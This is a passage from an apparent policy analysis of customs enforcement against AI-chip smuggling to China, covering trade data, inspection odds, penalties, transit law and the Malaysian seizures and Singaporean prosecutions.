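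The pattern fits smuggling well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from customs. An exporter in Malaysia does have a reason, and declaring the chips as "computer components" may keep them out of the server statistics.

Import and export figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries generally attribute goods to the country that made them, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a server is built in Penang and sold to China through a warehouse in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that pass through a free trade zone may be missing from the exporter's figures. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out.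 A server that leaves in December may arrive in January, so the two countries may count it in different years.

Freight costs and timing have too little effect to explain a sixfold gap. Differences in origin and classification could explain much more of it, as the nearly fourfold difference between Taiwan and the United States under 8471.80 shows. An analyst can test for this by adding up all three codes, which brings the American and Taiwanese totals close together. If the sixfold gap does not close in the same way, the main innocent explanation left would be an unusual amount of trade through third countries.

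Analysts can also look for sudden rises in one country's imports, as Wasil and colleagues propose, but lawful buyers cause these too. Imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March. De Soyres and colleagues think the surge early that year was probably due to buyers ordering before expected restrictions or tariffs. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the hardware on to China, but buyers were also hurrying to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

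Data centre capacity can help to separate these explanations, because servers need electricity. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion or more. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred in total. An analyst who compared the two figures would have had good reason to ask where the servers were.

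Trade statistics identify a route and a type of product, and they come out after the goods have moved, so an officer can't use them to choose which crate to open. They are most useful to the officials who decide how many inspectors each route should have.

### Tracing individual shipments

Some investigators use records of individual shipments instead. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, combined South-East Asian trade data with Chinese government and company records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which was roughly the price of one eight-chip server at the time. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) had earlier found six shipments of A100s and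 H100s, worth $642,060 in total, on their way to two Chinese companies.

C4ADS's 50 shipments are worth only about 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian statistics. This is partly because C4ADS counted only chips that the records name, so it would have missed a shipment declared as "electric components". It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The 50 shipments are strong evidence that diversion happens by these routes, but weak evidence about how a careful smuggler behaves. A customs service that trained its risk scores on them would be training them to find exporters who name the chip on the form.

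Buyers' purchase records can help inspectors choose which shipments to open. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. An investigator could start with the supplier named in such a contract and work back to the company that shipped the chips.

Outsiders can see only some of the records they would need to trace a shipment. In the United States, the cargo manifests of arriving ships are public unless a company asks for confidentiality, and data firms resell them. But much AI hardware travels by air, and air cargo manifests are not public. The declarations that American exporters file are also confidential. CBP, BIS and the Census Bureau can use them, but journalists and researchers normally cannot. Some other countries are more open. Commercial databases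 carry individual customs records from India and Vietnam, which may be one reason those countries appear in C4ADS's results.

Governments also keep information from each other. The exporting and importing countries' customs services each hold one declaration for a shipment, and neither automatically sees the other's. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after the October seizure, Malaysian officials would not name the chips' manufacturer, the final recipient, or the origin and destination countries. Unless they told foreign investigators privately, a customs service elsewhere could not search its own records for earlier shipments by the same people.

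### The chance of at least one find

Suppose a smuggling network sends n shipments past an inspection point. Inspectors open a fraction f of all shipments at random and recognise an illicit one with probability r when they open it. Each illicit shipment then has a probability fr of being caught. If the shipments are independent, they all get through with probability (1 − fr)^n, so:

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − fr)^n

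The table assumes that inspectors recognise 90% of the illicit shipments they open.

| Share of shipments inspected | Average share of illicit goods stopped | At least one find in 10 shipments | In 50 shipments | In 100 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 36% | 60% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 18% | 86% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

At an inspection rate of 5%, a network that sends 50 shipments will probably lose at least one, but on average about 48 will get through. Splitting the same number of chips into more shipments raises the chance that inspectors find some, but does not change the average loss. If someone moves 10,000 chips eight at a time, inspectors are almost certain to find at least one of the 1,250 shipments, whereas the chance of a find is only 4.5% if all 10,000 go in a single cargo. The average loss is 450 chips in both cases.

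The calculation overstates the chance of finding a network if the shipments are not independent. Suppose that inspectors recognise 90% of illicit shipments overall because one network in ten has papers that fool them every time, and they always recognise shipments from the rest. The chance of finding a network that sends 50 shipments then falls from 90% to 83%. It can't rise above 90% however many shipments the network sends, because inspectors never recognise shipments from one network in ten.

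A country breaking an international agreement could face the same 4.5% chance of being caught, because it might need only one undeclared shipment. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so a single cargo of 500 eight-chip B200 servers would reach a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents. To have a 90% chance of finding that cargo, inspectors would have to open every shipment, even if they recognised nine out of ten violations in the shipments they opened.

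### What a find is worth

The information from a seizure can matter more than the servers it stops. Officers who open an illicit crate may learn the names of the sender, the freight company and the first buyer, and they can trace the serial numbers back to the original sale. They can then search old declarations and watch for the next shipment.

Following up a find can prevent many more deliveries than seizing the shipment alone. At an inspection rate of 5%, the network that sends 50 shipments one after another gets about 48 through if it carries on after every loss. If the first find leads investigators to everyone involved and ends the operation, only about 19 get through on average. The same inspections would then prevent 62% of the deliveries instead of 4.5%. But if the smugglers set up a new company the following week, the number that get through is closer to 48. Investigators therefore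 need the staff and the legal reach to follow up what inspectors find.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power has come to light, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this share on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and set it higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes his earlier deals. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server builder Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers. An investigation can uncover diversion on this scale years later, but by then the buyers may already have used the servers.

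Epoch AI's 25% covers journalism, company audits and criminal investigations as well as customs work, and it includes hardware that reached its buyer before anyone noticed. Using it as the inspection rate in the formula would therefore be a mistake.

### Choosing by risk

Customs services seldom choose shipments at random. They may open only 5% of all shipments, but a smuggler's risk depends on the share of illicit shipments they open, which good selection can make much higher. If 40% of illicit shipments fall within the 5% that inspectors choose, they would stop 36% of illicit shipments, compared with 4.5% under random selection. The chance of catching at least one of ten illicit shipments would rise from 37% to almost 99%, with no extra inspections.

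Several signs could help inspectors choose which shipments to open. A shipment to one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 now deserves questions if it has no licence or valid exemption. Another sign is a little-known buyer that orders far more AI chips than it has a clear business use for, as in most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald reviews. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that officials compare the payments with customs records.

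Officers can catch some false descriptions without opening the shipment, by dividing the declared value by the declared weight. An AI rack is worth about $2,000 a kilogram, far more than most computer parts. If the exporter declares a rack as "components" at its true price, the value per kilogram will look too high for that description. If he also declares a false price, it may not match the insurance policy or the bank transfer.

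The size of an order is a less reliable sign. Nvidia had to inspect one customer's site because a $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI still includes those chips among its cases of alleged smuggling. A fixed size limit would also encourage smugglers to split their orders.

Smugglers can learn what raises a shipment's risk score, or hire a company with a long, clean record to ship for them. An authority can guard against both by choosing some shipments at random. If it opened 4% of shipments by risk score and another 1% at random, a smuggling network with flawless paperwork would still face a 36% chance of losing at least one of 50 shipments. Random checks usually find less than checks based on risk scores, so managers will be tempted to drop them.

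### False alarms

Even a good risk score flags mostly lawful cargo when violations are rare. Suppose 100,000 shipments pass in a year, and the score flags 80% of the illicit ones and 5% of the lawful ones.

| Share of shipments that are illicit | Illicit shipments flagged | Lawful shipments flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
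| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |

In the first row, inspectors open about 63 shipments for every illicit one. They can also misjudge the shipments they open. If they recognise 90% of the illicit ones and wrongly hold 1% of the lawful ones, they hold 72 illicit shipments and 50 lawful ones, so about four in ten of the shipments they hold are lawful.

The share of AI server shipments that are smuggled is unknown, but it's probably high compared with most of what customs officers look for. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The rate must be close to zero on routes to American data centres, so it must be well above 3% on some others. A customs service that concentrates on the high-rate routes will waste fewer inspections. The rate falls if the system also has to score every desktop computer and circuit board under the same HS codes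 as AI servers.

The cost to lawful trade looks bearable. If each of the 4,995 lawful shipments in the first row were a $4 million rack delayed by one day, the owners would lose a total of about $5.5 million a year in interest. Missed flights and idle data centres would add to this, perhaps by a lot. If inspectors repeatedly delay a supplier's shipments, the supplier will also complain to its government, and an authority with few finds to show may struggle to defend its programme.

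### What penalty would deter a smuggler

Suppose a smuggler who gets a server through makes a profit G, and one who gets caught loses the server, which cost C, and pays a penalty. The chance of being caught is p, which equals fr. Smuggling stops paying on average when the penalty is at least:

G × (1 − p) / p − C

The first part is the total profit on the servers that get through, on average, for each one inspectors catch. At p = 4.5%, that is about 21 servers, so the penalty has to offset the profit on about 21 sales, minus the value of the seized server.

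The B300 is one of Nvidia's newer AI chips. A server with eight of them sells for about $3 million in China, more than double the American price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). A smuggler who pays $1.5 million for the server and has no other costs would make a profit of $1.5 million.

| Chance that inspectors catch a shipment | Penalty needed per server caught |
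|---|---|
| 4.5% | $30.3 million |
| 10% | $12 million |
| 25% | $3 million |
| 50% | none |

Smugglers have other costs, including middlemen, freight and sometimes bribes. If these took half the markup on every server, whether or not it arrived, the penalty needed at 4.5% would fall to about $13.7 million, which is still many times the price of the server.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine for an American export violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1.5 million server, the maximum is $3 million, which deters only if inspectors catch at least a quarter of shipments. A shell company may not pay the fine at all. The act also allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Prison is harder to value in dollars, but it probably matters more to the people involved if they live in a country that would arrest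 or extradite them.

Penalties should work better against firms with a lawful business to lose. A server builder that sells billions of dollars of hardware a year would lose far more if it were barred from exporting than it could earn from a few diverted orders. The same is true of an established freight company. If these firms refuse suspicious customers, smugglers have to use slower and more expensive methods, even if customs officers miss some shipments.

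Enforcement can also increase the reward for smuggling each server, because seizing more servers or closing a route reduces the supply in China and tends to raise the price. If the price rose from $3 million to $4 million, the penalty needed to deter smuggling at 4.5% would rise from about $30 million to about $52 million. Higher prices still serve the purpose of the controls, because Chinese buyers get fewer chips for their money.

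### How many inspectors it would take

Trade statistics allow a rough estimate of the inspection work. The table gives estimates, made with the same method, for all American imports under the three HS codes and for Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia. An eight-chip server costs about $270,000 at the price per chip implied by Megaspeed's purchases.

| | US imports, 2025 | Taiwan to Malaysia, at the March 2025 rate |
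|---|---|---|
| Value of trade in a year | $251 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Share that is AI servers (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Price of an eight-chip server | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| Number of servers | 465,000 | 42,000 |
| Inspector-hours to examine all, at 4 hours each (assumed) | 1.86 million | 167,000 |
| Inspectors needed, at 1,600 hours a year each (assumed) | 1,160 | 104 |
| Inspectors needed to examine 5% | 58 | 5 |

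The American total is the $130 billion of imports recorded from January to July 2025, plus five more months at July's rate. The Malaysian total is one month's figure multiplied by twelve, and it may be too high because buyers were hurrying that month. Four hours of staff time would give two officers two hours to open a crate, compare the serial numbers with the papers and repack it.

The share of AI servers is a guess. At 25%, the number of inspectors would fall by half, and at 75% it would rise by half. Prices also vary. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each, and at that price there would be a third fewer servers. Many servers also arrive as parts of racks. If all the American hardware came in $4 million racks, there would be only about 31,000 racks to check, though each would take longer.

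The number of inspectors needed depends most on how long each examination takes. If inspectors only had to scan labels on sealed crates, at 15 minutes per server, about 73 of them could cover all the American imports. They would be trusting the label and the seal, so some full examinations would still be necessary.

Even inspecting every server would be affordable. At $150,000 per inspector, it would cost about $175 million a year for servers entering the United States, or 0.14% of their value. The Malaysian route would need about as many inspectors as a large airport might already have. Complete inspection is more realistic for AI servers than it was for shipping containers, because there are fewer servers and each is worth much more.

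These figures cover only servers that inspectors can identify from the declaration. On the Malaysian route, five inspectors could open about 2,080 crates a year, or 5% of the declared servers. If smugglers hid their servers among ten times as many shipments of components, and the inspectors checked only those, they would open 0.5% of them. The chance of finding at least one of 50 illicit shipments would then fall from 90% to 20%. Restoring it to 90% with random checks would take about 52 inspectors on that route, and most of them would spend the year inspecting ordinary computer parts.

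## Stopping a shipment and identifying what is in it

An officer who has selected a crate still needs a legal right to hold it and a way to identify its contents. That right can be hard to establish at a transit hub, because the sender and recipient are both abroad and the shipment may be legal under local law.

### Legal power over goods that are passing through

Customs officers have their widest powers over imports, which the state can tax or refuse. Goods in a free trade zone are physically inside the country, but customs law treats them as outside it for duties and taxes. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that smugglers use this arrangement to hide where a shipment came from. Malaysia's Free Zones Act of 1990 allows firms to repack and relabel goods in a commercial free zone. A commentary from Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School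 of Public Policy (2026) describes a similar gap in warehouses, where people can relabel and reroute goods between the points of entry to and exit from the country, which officials watch fairly closely.

The revised Kyoto Convention, the main treaty on customs procedures, has an optional annex on free zones that lets customs officers check goods there at any time, even though the goods are exempt from duty. But an officer who finds an AI server has to let it go if the papers describe it correctly and the host country has no rule against sending it on to China.

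World trade law limits the rules a host can make. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty at the core of the World Trade Organization (WTO), guarantees freedom of transit to goods whose journey begins and ends in other countries, even if they change aircraft or wait in a warehouse on the way. A member may require carriers to enter the goods with customs, but it may not delay them unnecessarily or treat them differently because of their origin or destination. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, adds that controls on transit must be no more burdensome than necessary to identify the goods and ensure they meet the transit requirements. A short examination to identify what is in a crate fits within these rules, but a restriction that applies only to American chips, or only to goods bound for China, is harder to defend.

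A trader who breaks customs law loses this protection, as a smuggler would by declaring AI servers as something else. For honestly declared goods, the host would need one of the security exceptions in Article XXI. These allow a member to protect its essential security interests by restricting goods meant for a military establishment, or by acting in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". They also allow a member to carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every country to control the transit of items related to weapons of mass destruction, so a rule aimed at such weapons has the strongest legal basis.

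The emergency exception has limits. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, because relations between Russia and Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014. But it rejected Russia's argument that Russia alone could judge whether the exception applied. In 2022 another panel found that American concerns about China's treatment of Hong Kong did not amount to an emergency. Malaysia might find it even harder to claim an emergency over chips that the United States wants to keep from China.

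These limits matter less in practice because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. China opened a WTO dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place. A government that detains a few crates of servers therefore runs little legal risk, though a permanent scheme to inspect all AI hardware in transit would be safer if a treaty backed it.

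### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, effective immediately, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). This gave Malaysian officers a local law to enforce. The rule covers transit because the act does. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the rule's stated purpose is to restrict chips that could be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction.

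That purpose comes from section 12 of the act, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The provision applies where someone knows or reasonably believes that goods may contribute to the spread of such weapons, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The link to Resolution 1540 helps Malaysia under trade law, but it is a strained basis for stopping servers that a Chinese internet company wants for a chatbot.

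The rule is also less clear than the announcement suggested. The ministry said that every shipment of these chips needed a permit, but section 12 requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows of, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, misuse. A freight company that suspects nothing might conclude that it doesn't have to notify anyone. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, quoted one person who wanted to know what companies had to report and what counted as notification. The ministry presented the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the strategic items list, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports*. Listing the chips would remove much of the doubt, because whether a shipment needs a permit would then depend on the item and not on what the shipper suspects.

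Thirty days' notice is long for cargo that may spend only hours or days at an airport, so a shipper has to know the route a month ahead and give notice before the goods leave the previous country. Leaving $13 million of servers idle for the whole period would cost about $107,000 in interest at 10% a year, but a company could avoid most of that by giving notice early, as it could under the draft treaty's 14-day rule. Officials can use the month to ask the manufacturer and the named recipient about the sale. The requirement also makes a sudden change of route suspicious.

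### The two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs has since announced two large seizures, both in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport.

| | First seizure | Second seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12.2 million) |
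| Value per server | about $180,000 | about $407,000 |
| Declared as | "computer components" | electric or electronic components |
| Origin and destination | two unnamed Asian countries | two unnamed Asian countries |

In June the servers arrived by air, with papers that listed Malaysia as a transit destination. According to The Straits Times, the airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, said that sending them on required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. The shipper had no permit, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). Customs confiscated the servers and called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. The October case was similar. It also involved a false description, a missing permit and a local company that officers asked to help with the investigation.

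Officials withheld the names of the chips' manufacturer, the destination country and the people behind the June shipment. This is common early in an investigation, as The Next Web noted, but it limits what outsiders can conclude. Each June server was worth less than half as much as each October server, and well below the earlier estimate of $270,000 for an eight-chip server. The June servers may have held older chips or fewer of them. The June total also includes duties and taxes, so the price before these was lower still.

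Customs also did not explain why officers opened these crates. What the seizures imply about the airport depends on whether the reason was a tip-off, a risk score or a routine check. They are good evidence that customs officers can recognise AI servers shipped under a false description, but they don't show how many others went through.

Customs linked both shipments to one smuggling network. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reported at least five connected cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments come to RM102.4 million, so either the other cases were small or the total was approximate. If customs is right about the connection, the network lost RM52.9 million of servers in June and was still using the same airport, with nearly the same false description, four months later. Smugglers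 may be slower to change routes than the low cost of a detour suggests, or enough of their shipments may have got through to make the losses acceptable.

Press reports of the two announcements mention no arrests or charges, and the October case was still under investigation at the end of that month. In November the government widened its inquiries. The trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was working with customs to find out whether chips they had imported later left the country (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported a wider review of shipments with help from customs and other enforcement agencies. An earlier Malaysian inquiry, into 2025 reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia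 servers in the country, had found no evidence of illicit trade.

The permit rule matters mainly because it determines what officers have to prove. To hold the June shipment, they had to show that the crates contained AI servers, that the papers described them as something else, and that nobody had a permit. They could show all of this at the airport without knowing who would end up using the servers or whether the unnamed destination was China.

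### Singapore's use of fraud law

Singapore uses a different legal basis. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows United Nations sanctions and the lists agreed by the main international export control groups, and does not require officials to enforce any single foreign country's controls. But according to the law firm Reed Smith, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry warned companies in a joint advisory on 4 April 2025 that they would not tolerate firms using their association with Singapore to deliberately evade other countries' controls. The government repeated this position in November 2026 in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It will act against fraud and dishonesty under Singapore's own laws.

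Four days after the advisory, Singapore Customs changed its declaration rules. Exporters and importers must now state the country of final destination, where previously they could use the recipient's address on the invoice. An exporter who names Malaysia, knowing that the servers will go on to China, is now making a false statement to Singapore officials.

The main prosecutions began before officials had stopped a shipment or identified what was in it. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 places and arrested nine people after an anonymous tip-off. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud over sales of about $390 million. In March, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, could say only that the servers had gone to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

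Prosecutors brought more charges in July 2026. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers (Singapore Police Force, *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges*, 2026). Another man allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Police froze a bungalow valued at 55 million Singapore dollars. In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a director whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, which brought the total charged to five people and six companies (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026).

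Those 917 servers are nine times as many as Malaysian customs seized in June and October. If prosecutors prove their case, it will show that an investigation of company records can uncover many more servers than an airport inspection. But the Malaysian officers had the servers in front of them, while the Singaporean police were reconstructing sales that ended in early 2025.

Fraud is also harder to prove than a missing permit. In the Megaspeed case, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere the companies had not declared, and they needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence in connection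 with the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been there since it began.

The American and Singaporean governments had also been slow to share what they knew. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country first learned of the Americans' interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials came to check the company's chips. The United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. The next day, Singapore's prime minister said his government was looking at whether the company had broken Singapore's laws.

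Singapore is also less useful for inspections than its position as a trading centre can suggest. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Companies there are billed for far more, but most of that hardware goes elsewhere. An officer at Changi airport cannot stop or inspect a server that a Singaporean company buys in Taiwan and sends straight to Malaysia.

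### China's checks at its own ports

China has reportedly inspected AI chip shipments more aggressively than either neighbour, for its own reasons. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent officials to key ports to check semiconductor imports strictly. The newspaper said the inspections first targeted the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export controls, and later extended to all advanced chips that breach those controls. Reuters could not verify the report, which it summarised in an article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

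If the report is right, China first stopped chips that the United States was willing to sell, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. When officers also began stopping smuggled chips, they were in effect enforcing the American controls, though the United States had no say in how long they would continue.

Beijing has since let in some foreign chips and held back others. AsiaOne cites a July 2026 report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200 chips in total. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had meanwhile ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. American officials would be unwise to rely on Chinese customs to keep chips out. Under an agreement to limit computing power, someone else would need to check China's reports of its own imports.

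### What the host wants

Officers in Malaysia, Singapore and China could open the same crate of smuggled AI servers and reach different decisions. Malaysian officers could hold it just because it had no permit. Singaporean officers would look for a false declaration or a breach of their own strategic goods law. In China, the decision would depend on which chips Beijing wanted to admit at the time.

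Malaysia acted under pressure from Washington and with a growing industry to protect. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that possible American controls threatened the country's data centre sector, and that banks had paused about half of the financing deals for new projects. Six days later, the new American rule made Malaysia one of the five countries that need licences. The rule may encourage the government to show that it deserves easier treatment. It could also make the government less cooperative, since Malaysia now faces the penalty it was trying to avoid. Pressure of this kind favours seizures that officials can announce, which are poor evidence of how thoroughly customs searches on an ordinary day.

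Singapore depends on its reputation as an honest place to trade, which gives it a reason to prosecute companies that lie to their suppliers. It has less reason to hold up transit cargo on another country's behalf, because shippers choose Singapore partly for its speed and neutrality.

The earlier calculation of the share caught assumed that officers stop every smuggled server they recognise, which depends on the host's motive. In that example, the three airports caught 6% before smugglers rerouted. If the host acted on only one find in four, the share would fall to 1.5%, the same as when three quarters of the smugglers went elsewhere. An authority choosing between two airports should therefore give as much weight to how each government treats its finds as to how much traffic each airport handles.

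### Five steps of identification

Once officers have a crate and the power to hold it, they can identify its contents in stages. The times in this table are rough estimates for one crated server with eight AI chips, except for the 16-month figure, which comes from Singapore's experience with Supermicro.

| Step | What it can establish | Time | What officers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The crate holds something built like a server | Minutes | An X-ray machine and a trained operator |
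| Opening | It is an AI server, and its chip modules are in place | One to two hours, with repacking | Lifting gear and protection against static |
| Reading labels | The stated model and serial numbers | Minutes outside, longer inside | A barcode reader and a guide to the product |
| Matching records | Who first bought it, and for what declared use | Seconds with a shared database; 16 months without a full answer in Singapore | The manufacturer's cooperation |
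| Powering up | The chips are genuine and of the stated model | An hour or more | A strong power supply and a technician |

X-ray images show shapes and densities, so an operator who knows the distinctive layout of an eight-chip server should be able to tell that a crate of "computer components" holds complete machines. These servers have eight large metal heat sinks, banks of fans and several power supplies. The image won't show which generation of chip is under the heat sinks. Airlines and freight handlers already screen much air cargo for explosives, often by X-ray, so customs could sometimes use an existing image. Many cargo scanners are too small for large racks, which ship in crates more than two metres tall.

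Officers can confirm what the image suggested by opening the crate and sliding out the server's tray. They can also see whether the chip modules, which account for most of the server's price, are there. They have to avoid static electricity, which can damage circuits without leaving a mark, and they may break seals that the manufacturer's warranty depends on. A technician from the manufacturer would reduce these risks, but might also warn the customer. At the four staff hours per server assumed earlier, the 72 servers from June would have taken 288 hours, or 36 working days for one officer.

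An officer who stops at this point can already prove that the shipment was falsely described. Customs officers also open computers for other reasons. Five days after the June seizure, officers found 4,760 vape cartridges of liquid containing methamphetamine hidden in the casings of central processing units.

**Reading labels.** The label on the outside of a server gives its model and serial number, and the boards and chip modules inside have their own labels. Officers need these because chips with very different legal treatment can look almost identical. Nvidia built the H200 to fit the same circuit board as the H100, for example, so an officer cannot safely tell them apart by shape. A label doesn't prove what a machine contains, because people can move labels or print new ones. Comparing the outer label with those inside makes smuggling harder, because a smuggler would have to change all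 of them consistently.

**Matching records.** With a server's serial number, the manufacturer can look up when it sold the server, to whom, and what the buyer said about its use. If an officer in Kuala Lumpur found a server that Aperia had told Dell was for its own use, Dell's record would contradict the shipment even if the customs papers were perfect. For a server sold through distributors, officers would also need the records of every later seller.

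Singapore's experience shows how slow this can be. Its police sought information relating to Supermicro and received what the Ministry of Home Affairs called "limited cooperation". They raised the problem with American officials on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but by 12 November 2026 they had still received only limited help. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's … Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) reports that Supermicro says it cooperated. Whoever is right, no customs service could hold cargo for 16 months while it waited for a reply. The interest alone on a $4 million rack would be about $530,000, and newer chips would have reduced its value by then.

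The United States could help with this without sending inspectors. It could require manufacturers to answer requests from approved foreign customs services within a day or two, or to record serial numbers and first buyers in a database that those services can search. Companies would object to revealing their customers. A system that reported only whether its records matched the declared sale would reveal much less, and an officer could still use it to decide whether to hold the shipment.

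The most reliable way to identify a chip is to power it up. Since the H100, Nvidia has installed a unique cryptographic key in each of its data centre chips during manufacture. A running chip can use the key to sign a statement of its identity, and a computer can check the signature against Nvidia's certificates, even if the chip's label is false. A technician can also test the chip's speed, as American laboratories do for H200s bound for China.

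Powering up a machine at an airport to identify its chips is difficult. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, more than three times what an ordinary Malaysian wall socket supplies. A 72-chip rack needs roughly 120 kilowatts and a supply of cooling liquid, so it can run only at a data centre or a specialised test site. Inspectors at the assembler's factory could avoid most of this work by recording each chip's signed identity during tests the factory already performs. Airport officers would then need to power up a machine only when its labels or records looked wrong.

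### Who pays for the delay

The owner of an innocent shipment usually bears the cost of an inspection. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs most international air cargo, an airline is not liable for damage that it can prove resulted from an act of a public authority in connection with the cargo's entry, exit or transit. The convention normally caps the airline's liability for other damage at 26 special drawing rights (roughly $35) per kilogram, unless the sender has declared a higher value. A server rack is worth about $2,000 per kilogram, far more than the cap. In the United States, federal law also bars most claims for damages over goods that customs officers detain.

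These rules protect customs services from expensive lawsuits but leave owners to rely on insurance or choose another route. A hub that often damages or delays lawful servers could lose the trade that made it a useful place to inspect. An authority could reduce this risk by promising a decision within 24 hours and paying for damage its officers cause. At 10% annual interest, a day's delay to a $13 million shipment costs about $3,600, which a government could afford to refund if the cargo turned out to be lawful.

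How much officers need to prove depends on why they stopped the shipment. Malaysian officers could hold the June shipment after opening it and finding AI chips without a permit. In Singapore, police also needed sales records to show that a buyer had lied. Inspectors counting chips under an international agreement would need every chip's serial number and, for at least a sample, the signed identity that a machine can produce only while it is running.

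## What inspection in transit misses

A customs officer can identify every chip in a crate without learning where the chips will be a month later or who will use them. How much this matters depends partly on how much computing power has reached China despite the controls, which is hard to measure because smugglers hide their sales.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it.

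Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts outside China, with allegations in indictments and press investigations that chips were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for unnoticed smuggling. The result is a median estimate of 530,000.

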